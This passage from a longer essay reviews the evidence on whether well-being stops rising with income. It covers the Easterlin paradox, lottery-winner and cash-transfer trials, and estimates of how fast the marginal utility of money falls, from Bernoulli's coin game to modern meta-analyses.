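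In *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) used Gallup data from 155 countries to test other economists' proposal that national income stops mattering to happiness above around $15,000 per person. The slope of life-evaluation ladder scores against log income was 0.25 below that level and 0.67 above it, so a given percentage rise in income went with a larger gain among rich countries. An extra dollar, however, went with a smaller gain in a rich country than in a poor one. This is diminishing marginal utility without satiation, at least up to the incomes of the richest countries.

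But comparing Denmark with Ghana may not show what would happen if Ghana grew. Proto and Rustichini's *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction* (2013) controlled for fixed differences between countries and found that satisfaction rose with GDP per person up to about $15,000 and then flattened. Easterlin attributed the happiness of rich countries partly to policy. The countries that industrialised first were also the first to adopt safety nets and worker protections, and they could do so while still fairly poor. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when its GDP per person was below $4,000 in 2011 dollars.

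### Short swings and long trends

Easterlin's main reply is that the data must cover a long enough period. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a short series that covers only a recovery will show happiness and income rising together even if they are unrelated in the long run. In *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020), Easterlin and O'Connor therefore estimated each country's long-run trends in happiness and GDP, and tested whether countries that grew faster also gained more happiness.

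Easterlin and O'Connor's answer depended on which countries they included. Their preferred test left out 13 formerly communist countries where the surveys began near the end of the economic collapse of the 1990s or after it, and so captured only the recovery. Gallup's poll began in 2005, too late to capture the collapse in any country, so when using its data they left out all the transition countries (those that had moved from central planning towards markets).

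The table shows their results, and its last column converts each one into the gain associated with a doubling of income. One extra percentage point of growth a year would produce that doubling in about 70 years.

| Data | Countries | Extra points of happiness per year for each extra point of growth | Distinguishable from zero? | Gain per doubling of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values surveys, at least 12 years | 54, without recovery-only countries | 0.001 | No | 0.07 |
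| Values surveys, at least 12 years | All 67 | 0.005 | Weakly | 0.35 |
| Gallup, at least 12 years | 96, without transition countries | 0.002 | No | 0.14 |
| Gallup, at least 12 years | All 123 | 0.006 | Yes | 0.42 |
| Gallup, at least 10 years | 104, without transition countries | 0.005 | Weakly | 0.35 |
| Gallup, at least 10 years | All 132 | 0.007 | Yes | 0.49 |

Leaving out the 13 recovery-only countries is defensible, because much besides income changed there. Those that grew faster did not gain more happiness than the others. But leaving them out removes many of the countries where income and happiness both rose most.

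Lowering the minimum length of the series from 12 years to 10 adds only eight countries to the 96 but more than doubles the estimate. The added countries include the Central African Republic, where income and life evaluation both fell, and Côte d'Ivoire, where both rose quickly. Easterlin and O'Connor interpret the change as short-term fluctuations distorting the result, but it could equally reflect the influence of a few unusual countries.

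O'Connor argues that the link between economic growth and happiness is negligible in any case, since even on the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth would take about 100 years to raise happiness by one point out of ten. But a century of such growth would make income only 2.7 times as high as it would otherwise have been, and a one-point gain is more than twice what comparisons between individuals imply for that increase, at Layard's figure of 0.3 points per doubling of income. Even the preferred estimate, from 54 countries, has a margin of error that includes both zero and Layard's figure.

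Easterlin and O'Connor also criticise a 2012 follow-up by Stevenson, Wolfers and a colleague for cutting long European series into ten-year segments. This objection doesn't apply to the 2008 study's overall trend for Europe, which ran from 1973 to 2007 and gave a slope of about 0.3. Long series don't always support the paradox either. In *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations between 1946-2019*, Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven used 118 series from 48 countries, each covering at least 20 years, and found a considerable correlation between growth and changes in happiness.

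### Emotional well-being in 33 European countries

Most of this debate is about how people evaluate their lives, but growth might improve those evaluations without improving daily feelings. Earlier studies using Gallup's yes/no questions found little or no link between national income and feelings. *Economic development and emotional well-being* instead used four rounds of the European Social Survey between 2006 and 2023, with about 178,000 respondents. Respondents reported how often in the past week they had felt happy, enjoyed life, felt sad or felt depressed, on a four-point scale from almost never to almost always.

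The researchers separated lasting differences between countries from changes within each country. Emotional well-being rose with GDP by similar amounts in both comparisons. When a country's GDP per person was 10 percent above its own average, emotional well-being was about 0.09 points higher out of 10, and life satisfaction about 0.12 points. The figure for life satisfaction is larger because those scores vary more. Relative to that variation, GDP was slightly more strongly linked to emotional well-being, with a correlation across countries of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for life satisfaction.

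Within countries, the link between GDP and emotional well-being showed some sign of flattening. Each further percentage rise in GDP went with a smaller gain in well-being, and in Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom the link was close to zero or negative. Comparisons between countries showed no flattening.

Easterlin could reasonably object to this study too. Four rounds are too few to separate a trend from the swings around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and the researchers say that having so few limits any test of adaptation. Europe's formerly communist countries also grew faster than its richer ones over much of this period, so they may account for much of the link within countries. The study is better evidence that feelings respond to national income than that the response lasts.

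### High satisfaction on very low incomes

For *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024), Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites around the world, in Indigenous and other communities that live mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Only 64 percent of the households received any cash during the study period, and at most sites the estimated income was below $1,000 per person a year. Yet average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and at four sites it was above 8. In Gallup's data for the 2022 World Happiness Report, no country with a GDP per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5.

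Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and best possible life, whereas Galbraith and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their lives. In countries where surveys have used both questions, satisfaction scores are 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than ladder scores, with larger differences in poor countries. This difference is too small to explain an average above 8. Cash income also understates what these households have, since they get much of their living directly from the land or sea.

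Other studies of such societies have had mixed results. *Happy without money* found that life satisfaction in communities in two countries was highest where people used money least. *Happy just because* found that satisfaction in three Indigenous societies was only slightly above neutral. Average satisfaction also varied widely among Galbraith and colleagues' own sites, and was as low as 5.1.

These results count against the idea that people need a high income to be satisfied with their lives. Satisfaction still rose with log income across the 19 sites, but factors other than wealth that differed between villages mattered more. The results don't show that the people interviewed wanted nothing more, since a fisher who rates her life 8 may still want a better boat or a clinic nearby.

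### Adaptation and rising aspirations

Easterlin explains the paradox by arguing that people judge their lives against a standard that rises with income. The standard can rise because the people around them are also getting richer, which is the social comparison account. It can also rise through hedonic adaptation, the rival account, in which a gain or loss in happiness fades as people get used to new circumstances.

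Adaptation and rising aspirations often occur together, but they have different implications for satiation. Someone who adapts to her new dishwasher may stop noticing it without wanting a better one. If her aspirations also rise, she starts to want a bigger kitchen. Jebb and colleagues' finding that satiation points are higher in richer regions is consistent with rising aspirations, as are the survey data Easterlin studied on Americans' desire for ten consumer goods.

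People don't adapt to everything. Most of the countries in Easterlin and O'Connor's data became happier over long periods, which could not happen if everyone always returned to a fixed level. According to O'Connor, Easterlin thought that people adapt less to changes in their family life and health than to changes in income, and that full employment and a strong safety net bring lasting gains in happiness. China is one of his main examples. In the 1990s its GDP soared, but happiness fell as people lost secure jobs and welfare benefits. Happiness recovered after the government began to restore them.

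Some indirect evidence also suggests that people adapt to income. Stevenson and Wolfers found that well-being responded about five times as strongly to the ups and downs of the business cycle as to lasting differences in income between countries. They had expected the opposite, since people can draw on savings to get through a bad year. Adaptation would explain the stronger response to the business cycle, because people have little time to get used to a short change. But recessions also bring layoffs and fear of layoffs, which hurt people in ways that a fall in average income doesn't measure.

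People also seem to adapt more easily to a rise in income than to a fall. Easterlin and O'Connor argue that when incomes fall, people compare their income with its previous peak, partly because they took on mortgages and other debts when they could afford them. This would explain why a recession makes people unhappy even though their neighbours are losing income too.

Stevenson and Wolfers conclude that their results rule out complete adaptation to higher income, since people in richer countries remain more satisfied, but allow for partial adaptation. In that case, each rise in income would leave a lasting gain smaller than the one people felt at first, and well-being could still keep rising with income indefinitely.

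### Changes in how people use the scale

A flat trend could also result from a change in how people use the answer scale. Someone who rated her life 7 in both 1960 and 1970 may have been equally satisfied both times, or she may have become more satisfied but applied a stricter standard for a 7. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) call this change in standard rescaling, and distinguish a scale shift, in which every score comes to require a better life, from a scale stretch, in which each step comes to cover a larger difference.

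Prati and Senik try to measure rescaling using archived American surveys in which people rated both their current life and their life some years earlier. If people surveyed in 1970 rated their 1960 lives at 5, but people surveyed in 1960 rated their lives at 7, the difference suggests that the meaning of the ratings had changed. After correcting for this, Prati and Senik find that Americans' well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, in line with GDP, health and education.

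The correction depends on memory, which may be unreliable. People who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it felt. It is also hard to tell rescaling from rising aspirations, because in both cases people expect more of a life before they call it good. If the person in 1970 has rescaled, she feels better off but gives the same number, whereas if her aspirations have risen, she is no more satisfied than before. Either could produce the same answers to both questions.

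Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, study the separate problem of whether the steps on a scale are equal. Going from 8 to 9 might take a larger improvement in well-being than going from 5 to 6. Their experiments suggest that most people use scales nearly linearly. When they allowed for plausible departures from linearity in published research, most findings about whether something raises or lowers well-being held up, but comparisons of how much different things matter often did not. It is therefore risky to infer the exact shape of a utility curve from survey scores. Happiness could appear to flatten at high incomes only because each step near the top of the scale takes a larger improvement in well-being.

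### Flat happiness and growing wants

Even if a country's average happiness really stayed flat, its people could still want more. For example, a woman might earn $50,000 and think she needs $100,000 to live well. Years later she earns $100,000, but now thinks she needs $200,000. If her satisfaction depends on how much of her target she has reached, it hasn't changed, although the gap has doubled in dollars. Her neighbour's income also rises from $50,000 to $100,000, but he never wanted more than $50,000, so his satisfaction is flat too. Both would report flat happiness in a survey over time, so their answers couldn't show that only the neighbour is satiated.

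Extra income might also be valuable but bring harms that cancel the benefit. O'Connor lists pollution, congestion and weakening social ties among the possible harms of growth, and cites research in which happiness was more likely to rise alongside growth where inequality was not increasing and social ties were not weakening.

Other evidence suggests that the neighbour's case does not describe whole countries well. If most people had enough, richer people should be no happier than those on middle incomes, but they are happier, which is the first half of the paradox. A modest loss of income should also have little effect on happiness, yet Easterlin and O'Connor report that American happiness fell to its lowest recorded level in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

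Satiation is an even less plausible explanation in the poorest countries. Nigeria's GDP per person was below $1,000 in 1990 and, by O'Connor's figures, more than quintupled by 2012, while average life satisfaction fell. Nigerians probably didn't have all they wanted at $1,000 a year. Either the benefits didn't reach most of them, or something else offset the gains, or their aspirations rose at least as fast as their incomes.

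A rising trend in happiness would not settle whether wants are satiable either, because happiness would also rise in a country whose people had fixed, limited wants and were still meeting more of them.

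## Lottery winners and cash grants

Surveys can't show whether money makes people happier or happier people earn more. Studying people who receive money by chance avoids this problem. If a draw decides who gets $100,000 and who gets nothing, the two groups should be alike in other ways, so a later difference in their happiness probably comes from the money. Arslan contrasts the snapshot surveys behind the happiness plateau with this kind of evidence from *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020).

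### The Illinois lottery winners

The most famous study of lottery winners, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), is also one of the smallest. The psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners' ratings of their past, present and expected future happiness did not differ significantly from their neighbours'. In *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident*, The New Republic answers the question of whether a lottery can buy happiness with "No, according to a classic study". Replication Index (2026) suggests that the underlying theory, that people adapt to almost anything, became popular because it seemed to explain why many people with objectively good lives find it hard to be happy.

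With so few winners, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the prizes had no effect. The average prize was $1.18 million in 2011 dollars. Lindqvist and colleagues recalculated the result as a gain in happiness of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, with a standard error of 0.025. For the average prize, that is a gain of about 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.74. Spread over 20 years, such a prize would add about $71,000 a year. For a household living on $47,000, the usual survey slope of 0.38 standard deviations per unit of log income implies a gain of 0.35 standard deviations. The Illinois data are therefore compatible with both complete adaptation and the full gain expected from surveys.

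Brickman and his colleagues also chose their comparison group from phone books rather than from lottery players, so even a clear difference between the groups might have reflected the kind of person who plays the lottery.

### Swedish winners 5 to 22 years later

Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players in 2016 about draws held between 1994 and 2011. They knew enough about each lottery to compare only people with the same chance of winning. In a monthly subscription lottery, they matched each winner of at least a million kronor (about $145,000) with four subscribers of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets that month but did not win a large prize. The other players had won a place on a television show through a scratch card, and a second draw set their prize. Some won lump sums of $7,000 to $700,000, and others won monthly payments of $1,400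 to $7,000 for 10 to 50 years. The researchers compared these winners only with people who had drawn from the same set of prizes in the same year.

In the sample, 747 people had won nothing, 1,953 had won less than $100,000 after tax, and 662 had won more. The researchers published their analysis plan before seeing the answers, and the invitation letter did not mention lotteries. About 69 percent responded, and prize size did not affect how likely people were to respond.

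The table gives the estimated effect of each $100,000 won.

| Measure | Effect in standard deviations | 95 percent margin | Effect in points on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 | 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 10 |
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 | 0.09 on a scale of 1 to 6 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 | 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 10 |
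| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 | 0.07 on a scale of 12 to 48 |

Winning the lottery made people slightly more satisfied with their lives. Lindqvist and colleagues estimate that a $100,000 prize raises life satisfaction about as much as shortening a daily commute by 25 to 40 minutes. A prize of that size adds a modest amount to lifetime income, equal to about $6,000 a year for 20 years. When the researchers converted prizes to yearly income this way, the slope of life satisfaction against log income was 0.38, about the same as in ordinary surveys. This suggests that the surveys give roughly accurate estimates of how much money improves people's evaluation of their lives.

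The slope for happiness was 0.17, well below the survey figure. Surveys may therefore overstate the effect of money on feelings, perhaps because happier people earn more. But the margin of error for happiness includes both zero and an effect as large as the one on life satisfaction, and the two estimates moved closer together when the researchers left out prizes above $580,000. The happiness question also partly measured people's overall judgment of their lives, since it asked how happy they were "all things considered". The mental health questions, which asked about feelings over the previous two weeks, come closer to measuring experienced well-being.

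The gains in life satisfaction and happiness showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.058 standard deviations and happiness by 0.038, though the effect on happiness fell just short of statistical significance. Only the effect on satisfaction with finances shrank with time. Early and late winners may differ in other ways. Nobody answered the survey within five years of winning, so it could also have missed a brief early rise in happiness. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with complete adaptation.

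Most of the improvement came from more people choosing scores near the top of the life satisfaction scale. Winning had almost no effect on how many people gave very low scores. This fits what Killingsworth and colleagues suggest, that money can't relieve some kinds of misery, although few people gave such low scores in the first place.

Several earlier lottery studies had reported much larger effects. A 2007 British study of 137 winners, whose prizes averaged $8,800, found that medium-sized wins improved mental health two years later. The improvement was equivalent to 2.95 standard deviations per $100,000, more than 200 times the Swedish estimate. Lindqvist and colleagues show how small samples can produce such large estimates. Even if the true effect were at the top of their own margin of error, an earlier Swedish study of 626 winners would have had only a 6.5 percent chance of detecting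 it, and any significant result would, on average, have overstated the effect almost sevenfold. Money (2019) describes a German study of several hundred winners that also found that wins raised satisfaction with life.

### Gifts of $10,000 in seven countries

Lotteries reach only people who play them, and most winners in these studies live in rich countries. *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) reports an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries, while a control group received nothing. According to Newser's *Unusual Experiment Suggests Money Can Buy Happiness* (2022), recipients had to spend the money within three months and reported their happiness again three months later. They were happier than the control group and remained so at six months.

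Recipients in lower-income countries gained three times as much happiness as those in higher-income countries. Pinker reports in *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?* that, within a country, people earning $10,000 a year gained twice as much as people earning $100,000. Both comparisons point to diminishing marginal utility, but the decline is slow. Under logarithmic utility, an extra $10,000 in a year would be worth about seven times as much to the person earning $10,000, because it would double her income but raise the richer person's by only a tenth. The observed ratio may be smaller because a surprise gift might cheer rich and poor alike, whatever it buys, which would make their gains look more similar.

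Dwyer and Dunn could detect a benefit for people with household incomes up to $123,000. Above that income, the estimated benefit was too small to distinguish from zero with this number of people. Newser's summary wrongly presented the figure as a limit, saying money buys happiness "Unless you make $123K a year". Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, note that the benefit fell in a straight line with log income. If it halves between $10,000 and $100,000, the same line reaches zero at $1 million. Taken literally, that would be a satiation point, but it is far above the incomes at which the experiment could detect a benefit, and a gift of $10,000 would hardly change a millionaire's life.

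Kaiser and Oswald also warn that the decline may be only in people's answers, since the steps on a happiness scale may not represent equal changes in happiness. Randomly assigning the money doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't change how people use the scale. Kaiser and Oswald's instinct is that Dwyer and Dunn are right, and Kaiser and Lepinteur's later experiments on how people use such scales support that view.

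### Monthly payments

Regular payments to very poor households usually raise well-being. *Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) covers 3,365 households in Malawi, in villages that the government had randomly assigned to receive cash at once or later. After a year's worth of payments, caregivers in the first group were more satisfied with their lives and more hopeful about the future. In rural Zambia, the American Institutes for Research evaluated payments to women in 90 communities and found that happiness was 7.5 percentage points higher after three years and 10 points higher after four. *Systematic Review on the Impact of Various Types of Universal Basic Income* includes seven studies of general mental health and psychological well-being in low- and middle-income countries, and all seven reported improvements. Exceptions include a trial in Ecuador that Lindqvist and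 colleagues cite.

Trials in the United States have been less encouraging. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) cite a count of 181 American programmes that have paid out regular, unconditional cash. One of the largest gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. The larger payment was about 40 percent of recipients' initial household income. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients reported higher well-being than the control group in the first year, but not afterwards. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, also found large but temporary improvements in stress and in having enough to eat.

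A single payment did no better in *How effective is more money?*, in which Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues gave 699 Americans $2,000 each, about two months' income, and surveyed them one, six and fifteen weeks later. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, cite this trial, among others, as evidence that the gains seen in poor countries do not carry over to rich ones.

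Bohmann and colleagues' own trial in Germany found the opposite. From 2021 to 2024, 107 people received €1,200 a month, tax-free, while a control group of 1,580 did not. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone when they joined, and had net incomes between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. Over the three years, the payments raised general life satisfaction by 0.35 standard deviations and mental health by 0.31, and these gains stayed roughly constant while the payments lasted. Eighteen months after the payments stopped, recipients still scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than the control group on an index combining mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose, compared with 0.38 during the programme.

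The gain in satisfaction with income, by contrast, fell from 0.68 standard deviations after six months to 0.35 by the end of the programme, and was later indistinguishable from zero. Bohmann and colleagues think that recipients got used to the income but kept the changes it had allowed them to make. Recipients slept more, spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends, and became more satisfied with their work in the second half of the programme. They also saved about a third of the money, so some of the lasting benefit may come from having about €14,000 in the bank.

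### Why the results differ

The size of the payments explains only part of the disagreement. A rough prediction for each trial is the survey slope, 0.38, times the natural logarithm of the ratio of new income to old.

| Country | Rise in income | Predicted gain in life satisfaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (per $100,000 won) | 13%, if spread over 20 years | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| United States ($1,000 a month) | 40% for three years | 0.13 | Higher well-being in year one, no gain in years two and three |
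| Germany (€1,200 a month) | 62% for three years | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The Swedish result is close to the prediction. The American gain was short-lived, while the German one was about twice as large as the effect expected from a permanent rise in income. The American recipients were poorer than the German ones, so diminishing marginal utility implies that their gain should have been larger.

Bohmann and colleagues point out that the American households had three members on average, so recipients had less personal control over the money. Sharing the money among more people can't be the whole explanation, because the 40 percent is already a share of household income. Germany's health insurance and safety net might also have left German recipients freer to spend on things that improved their lives.

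Some of the German effect may come from disappointment in the control group. More than two million people had applied, and the control group knew that others were getting €1,200 a month. The group's average life satisfaction, measured over several questions, fell by 0.11 standard deviations from where it started, which accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the groups. Bohmann and colleagues tested for disappointment and think it an unlikely explanation. But the trial's preregistration did not list the well-being questions, and a planned check using stress hormones in hair failed because too few people gave samples. With 107 recipients, the effect on general life satisfaction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.51.

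The findings also depend on when people are surveyed. In *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, the economist Eva Vivalt observes that if the American trial had ended after a year, the researchers might have wrongly concluded that the payments made people durably better off. Dwyer and Dunn stopped at six months, so their recipients might later have followed either the American pattern or the Swedish one.

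Vivalt considers adaptation a strong candidate explanation for why the American gains faded, but lists several others. Recipients may have expected the money to change their lives more than it did. Almost everyone in the trial expected to find another acceptable job within six months of leaving one, but only about a third of those who left a job found one in that time. New possessions also brought new expenses, as when someone buys a car and a thief breaks into it. The first year coincided with the worst of the pandemic, when spare cash may have been unusually useful.

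Bohmann and colleagues suggest that people adapt less to regular payments than to a lump sum, but the evidence for this is weak. The effect of the monthly American payments faded, and in Sweden only the lump-sum winners showed clear gains. The Swedish comparison is uncertain because the monthly prizes were larger on average, which may have reduced the effect of each dollar.

Finally, a payment that replaces other income adds less than its face value. The German researchers excluded people on long-term unemployment benefits because the state could have cut those benefits by as much as the payment. In the American trial, recipients worked somewhat less. Incomes also rose in both groups, so the $1,000 was a smaller boost relative to income each year.

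### The range of wealth these studies cover

None of these studies tests whether well-being levels off among the rich. Only eight people in the Swedish sample had won more than $1 million. Even a $1 million prize, spread over 20 years, would raise the median household's annual income in that sample from $47,000 to about $107,000, a little more than double. Brickman's winners had larger prizes, but there were only 22 of them.

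Within this range, lottery data are also a poor measure of how fast the value of money falls as people get richer. Lindqvist and colleagues consider a typical household that has $1.37 million of future income and wins $400,000. The last dollar of the prize is worth 77 percent as much as the first if utility is logarithmic, and 60 percent as much if η is 2, which implies a ceiling on utility. The average effect per dollar would differ only slightly between the two cases, and the margins of error are far too wide to detect the difference.

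In a Swedish lottery study, prizes raised well-being among the poorest third of households by less than the survey relationship between income and well-being would predict. For other households, the effect was roughly as predicted. If that result holds up, the steep rise in well-being at low incomes in surveys is partly due to causes other than money, such as illness that makes people both poor and unhappy. The value of extra money would then fall more slowly as income rises than surveys suggest.

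A prize also makes the winner richer than her neighbours. Lindqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of being richer than others from the benefit of having more money, so their results don't show what would happen if everyone's wealth rose together.

These studies also do not measure whether people want more. Vivalt reports that nobody in the American trial was seen to turn down the payments, although by the second year recipients were no happier than people getting $50 a month. We would expect this if people want money for reasons other than its effect on their mood, or if they overestimate that effect. But their acceptance of the payments is weak evidence against satiation, because accepting took almost no effort, and someone who wanted nothing more for herself could have given the money away.

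## How fast the value of extra money falls

The logarithmic utility function that the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 has an η of 1. Most later estimates of η are somewhat higher. If η stays above 1 at all incomes, utility has a ceiling.

### Bernoulli's coin game

Bernoulli was trying to solve a puzzle that his cousin Nicolas had posed. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if it happens on the second, four on the third, and so on. Paul has one chance in two of winning one ducat, one in four of winning two, and one in eight of winning four, so each possible toss adds half a ducat to his average winnings. The number of tosses has no limit, so the average is infinite. Yet Bernoulli thought any sensible person would gladly sell Paul's place in the game for 20 ducats.

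His solution, in a Latin paper translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), was to average the utility of the prizes instead of the prizes themselves. He assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has, which makes total utility the logarithm of wealth. The game is then worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten, four to someone who owns a hundred, and six to someone who owns a thousand. By the same formula, a player would need to own nearly 300 billion ducats for the game to be worth 20.

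If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. A 10 percent raise is then worth the same to two people when one earns ten times as much as the other, because the richer person gets ten times as many dollars but each is worth a tenth as much. Killingsworth points out that people's actual incomes also differ by large multiples, which offsets the falling value of each dollar. Someone whose salary grows by a steady percentage may never notice that each extra dollar is worth less, even though the same money would do far more for a poorer person.

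Bernoulli knew that his rule had exceptions, but he thought they were rare. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that sum more than a poorer man does.

His paper also quotes a 1728 letter from another Swiss mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, who solved the puzzle differently. Cramer supposed that any sum above about 17 million ducats would give him no more pleasure than 17 million. This is satiation in the strict sense, and Cramer calculated that it makes the game worth 13 ducats. He then admitted that 100 million ducats bring more satisfaction than 10 million, though not ten times as much, and suggested that value might instead grow with the square root of wealth. In that case η is 0.5, utility has no upper limit, and the game is worth less than three ducats. People's reluctance to pay much for the game is therefore compatible with satiation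 and with two kinds of unlimited utility.

The puzzle returns if the prizes grow fast enough. Suppose Peter paid 4 ducats for heads on the first toss, 16 on the second, 256 on the third, and the square of the previous prize after that. The logarithm of the prize would double with each toss while its probability halved, so the average utility would be infinite. Only a utility curve with a ceiling gives every game of this kind a finite value. But that is weak evidence that people's utility has a ceiling. They could refuse to pay a fortune for the game simply because Peter couldn't cover the prizes.

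### Estimates from happiness surveys

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated η from about 212,000 answers to questions about happiness or life satisfaction, taken from six surveys that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They assumed that income affects happiness according to the standard formula, and allowed for other influences such as age, education, marriage and employment. They tried values of η from 0 to 3 to find the one that best fitted the answers.

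The best estimate from the pooled surveys was 1.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.37. The six separate surveys gave estimates between 1.19 and 1.34, which is close agreement given how much the countries and questions differed. The pooled interval excluded 1, the value for logarithmic utility, but the intervals for four of the six surveys included it.

Layard and colleagues also checked whether steps near the top of the answer scale cover larger differences in happiness, which would raise the estimate. They found some sign of this in Germany, where the same people answered every year and happier people's answers fluctuated less, after allowing for changes in their circumstances. Correcting for this lowered the combined estimate only to 1.24.

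A more serious limitation is that the estimate covers only people aged 30 to 55 with ordinary incomes. The researchers dropped the 5 percent with the highest incomes for people in their circumstances and the 5 percent with the lowest. This was reasonable, since many such incomes are probably errors or temporary.

Other happiness data imply different values of η. Killingsworth found that well-being rises linearly with log income, which implies an η of 1. Stevenson and Wolfers found that life evaluation rose more steeply with log income among richer countries than among poorer ones, which implies an η below 1 and no ceiling on life evaluation.

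### Estimates from saving, work and taxes

Economists can also infer η from how people time their spending when interest rates change. Someone who saves spends less now so that she can spend more later. If her η is high, extra spending in a good year is worth little to her, so she prefers to keep her spending steady and postpones little of it even when interest rates rise. In the standard model, a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate increases the annual growth rate of her spending by 1/η percentage points. The model assumes that she plans rationally and can borrow freely. People who can't borrow may respond little to interest rates whatever their η is, which would push estimates of η up.

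Decisions about how much to work provide similar information. Suppose a woman's hourly wage doubles. If she keeps the same hours, her income doubles too, so with an η of 1 an extra dollar is worth half as much to her. The two changes cancel out, so she has as much reason as before to work another hour. She will want to work less if η is above 1 and more if it is below 1. This assumes that her income does not change how much she values an hour of leisure.

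Economists estimate η from tax rates by assuming that governments try to make every taxpayer give up the same amount of utility. If utility is the logarithm of income (η = 1), equal sacrifice means that everyone pays the same percentage, so a progressive tax implies an η above 1. The formula is η = ln(1 − marginal rate) / ln(1 − average rate). If a person pays 25 percent of her income in tax and 35 percent of her next pound, η is 1.5. But politicians also set taxes to please voters and to avoid discouraging work, so the result may reflect politics more than the value of money.

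### Caution over small bets

If extra money loses value quickly, people should be cautious, because a loss lowers their utility more than an equal gain raises it. Bernoulli's example is a merchant whose cargo, worth 10,000 rubles, has a 5 percent chance of being lost at sea. Insurance costs 800 rubles, while the average loss is 500. With logarithmic utility, the merchant should buy it only if his other wealth is below about 5,000 rubles. Economists can reverse this calculation and estimate η from people's insurance choices. If a merchant with 50,000 rubles of other wealth bought the same insurance, his η would have to be above 5.

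Estimates from choices like this vary widely. Layard and colleagues cite estimates of η close to 0 from a study of game-show contestants and above 10 from a study of insurance buyers. The value of η would have to be around 30 or higher to explain why shares earn so much more than safe assets.

Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) gives a reason to distrust the high figures. Suppose a woman would refuse a coin toss that wins her $11 or loses her $10, however rich she was. If the curvature of her utility is the only reason, the next $11 must be worth no more to her than the last $10 she already has. The value per dollar therefore falls by at least one eleventh. She would also refuse the bet if she were $11 richer, so the value must fall by at least another eleventh of what remains over the following $11, and so on. By the time she is $1,100 richer, an extra dollar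 is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was.

If one unit is the average value to her of each of her last ten dollars, the shrinking gains from extra money add up to at most 110 units, however much she wins. Losing $100 would take away at least 122 units, because each dollar matters more as she gets poorer. She would therefore refuse any coin toss that could lose her $100, no matter how large the prize.

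Hardly anyone is that cautious, yet many people would refuse the small bet. For someone with $50,000, curvature could explain the refusal only if η were about 450. Rabin concluded that caution over small bets must have another cause, and suggested loss aversion, people's tendency to dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain.

Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, tested this in an experiment with a similar bet. One rival explanation was that people treat a 50 percent chance of winning as if it were smaller. The researchers therefore measured the probability that each participant treated as a half, for example 63 percent, and offered them the bet at those odds. They found that neither distorted probabilities nor the curvature of utility helped to explain the refusals, and attributed them entirely to loss aversion.

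Some economists have replied that Rabin's argument works only if people judge a bet by its effect on their total wealth. Schechter (2006) explains in another paper called *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that the problem does not arise if people consider only the income from the bet. This may rescue the theory, but it makes bets less useful for estimating η, because how a person values a $10 prize by itself reveals little about how much she would value a second million.

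Estimates from small bets therefore deserve little weight. Larger risks, such as losing a house in a fire, are more informative because the curvature of utility could matter there, but loss aversion may inflate those estimates too. Rabin's argument does not apply directly to estimates from saving or taxes, which don't depend on people's attitudes to gambling.

### Combined estimates and official values

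*New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* estimates the British elasticity at 1.5 by combining evidence from taxes, saving, consumer demand and insurance. The four methods gave compatible results.

A much larger meta-analysis pooled 1,711 estimates from 158 American and British studies and found an average of 1.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.05. Studies of saving, which made up most of the sample, averaged 1.7, while studies of consumer demand averaged 1.2. Older studies averaged 1.9 and newer ones 1.1. None of these differences was statistically significant in an analysis that considered them together.

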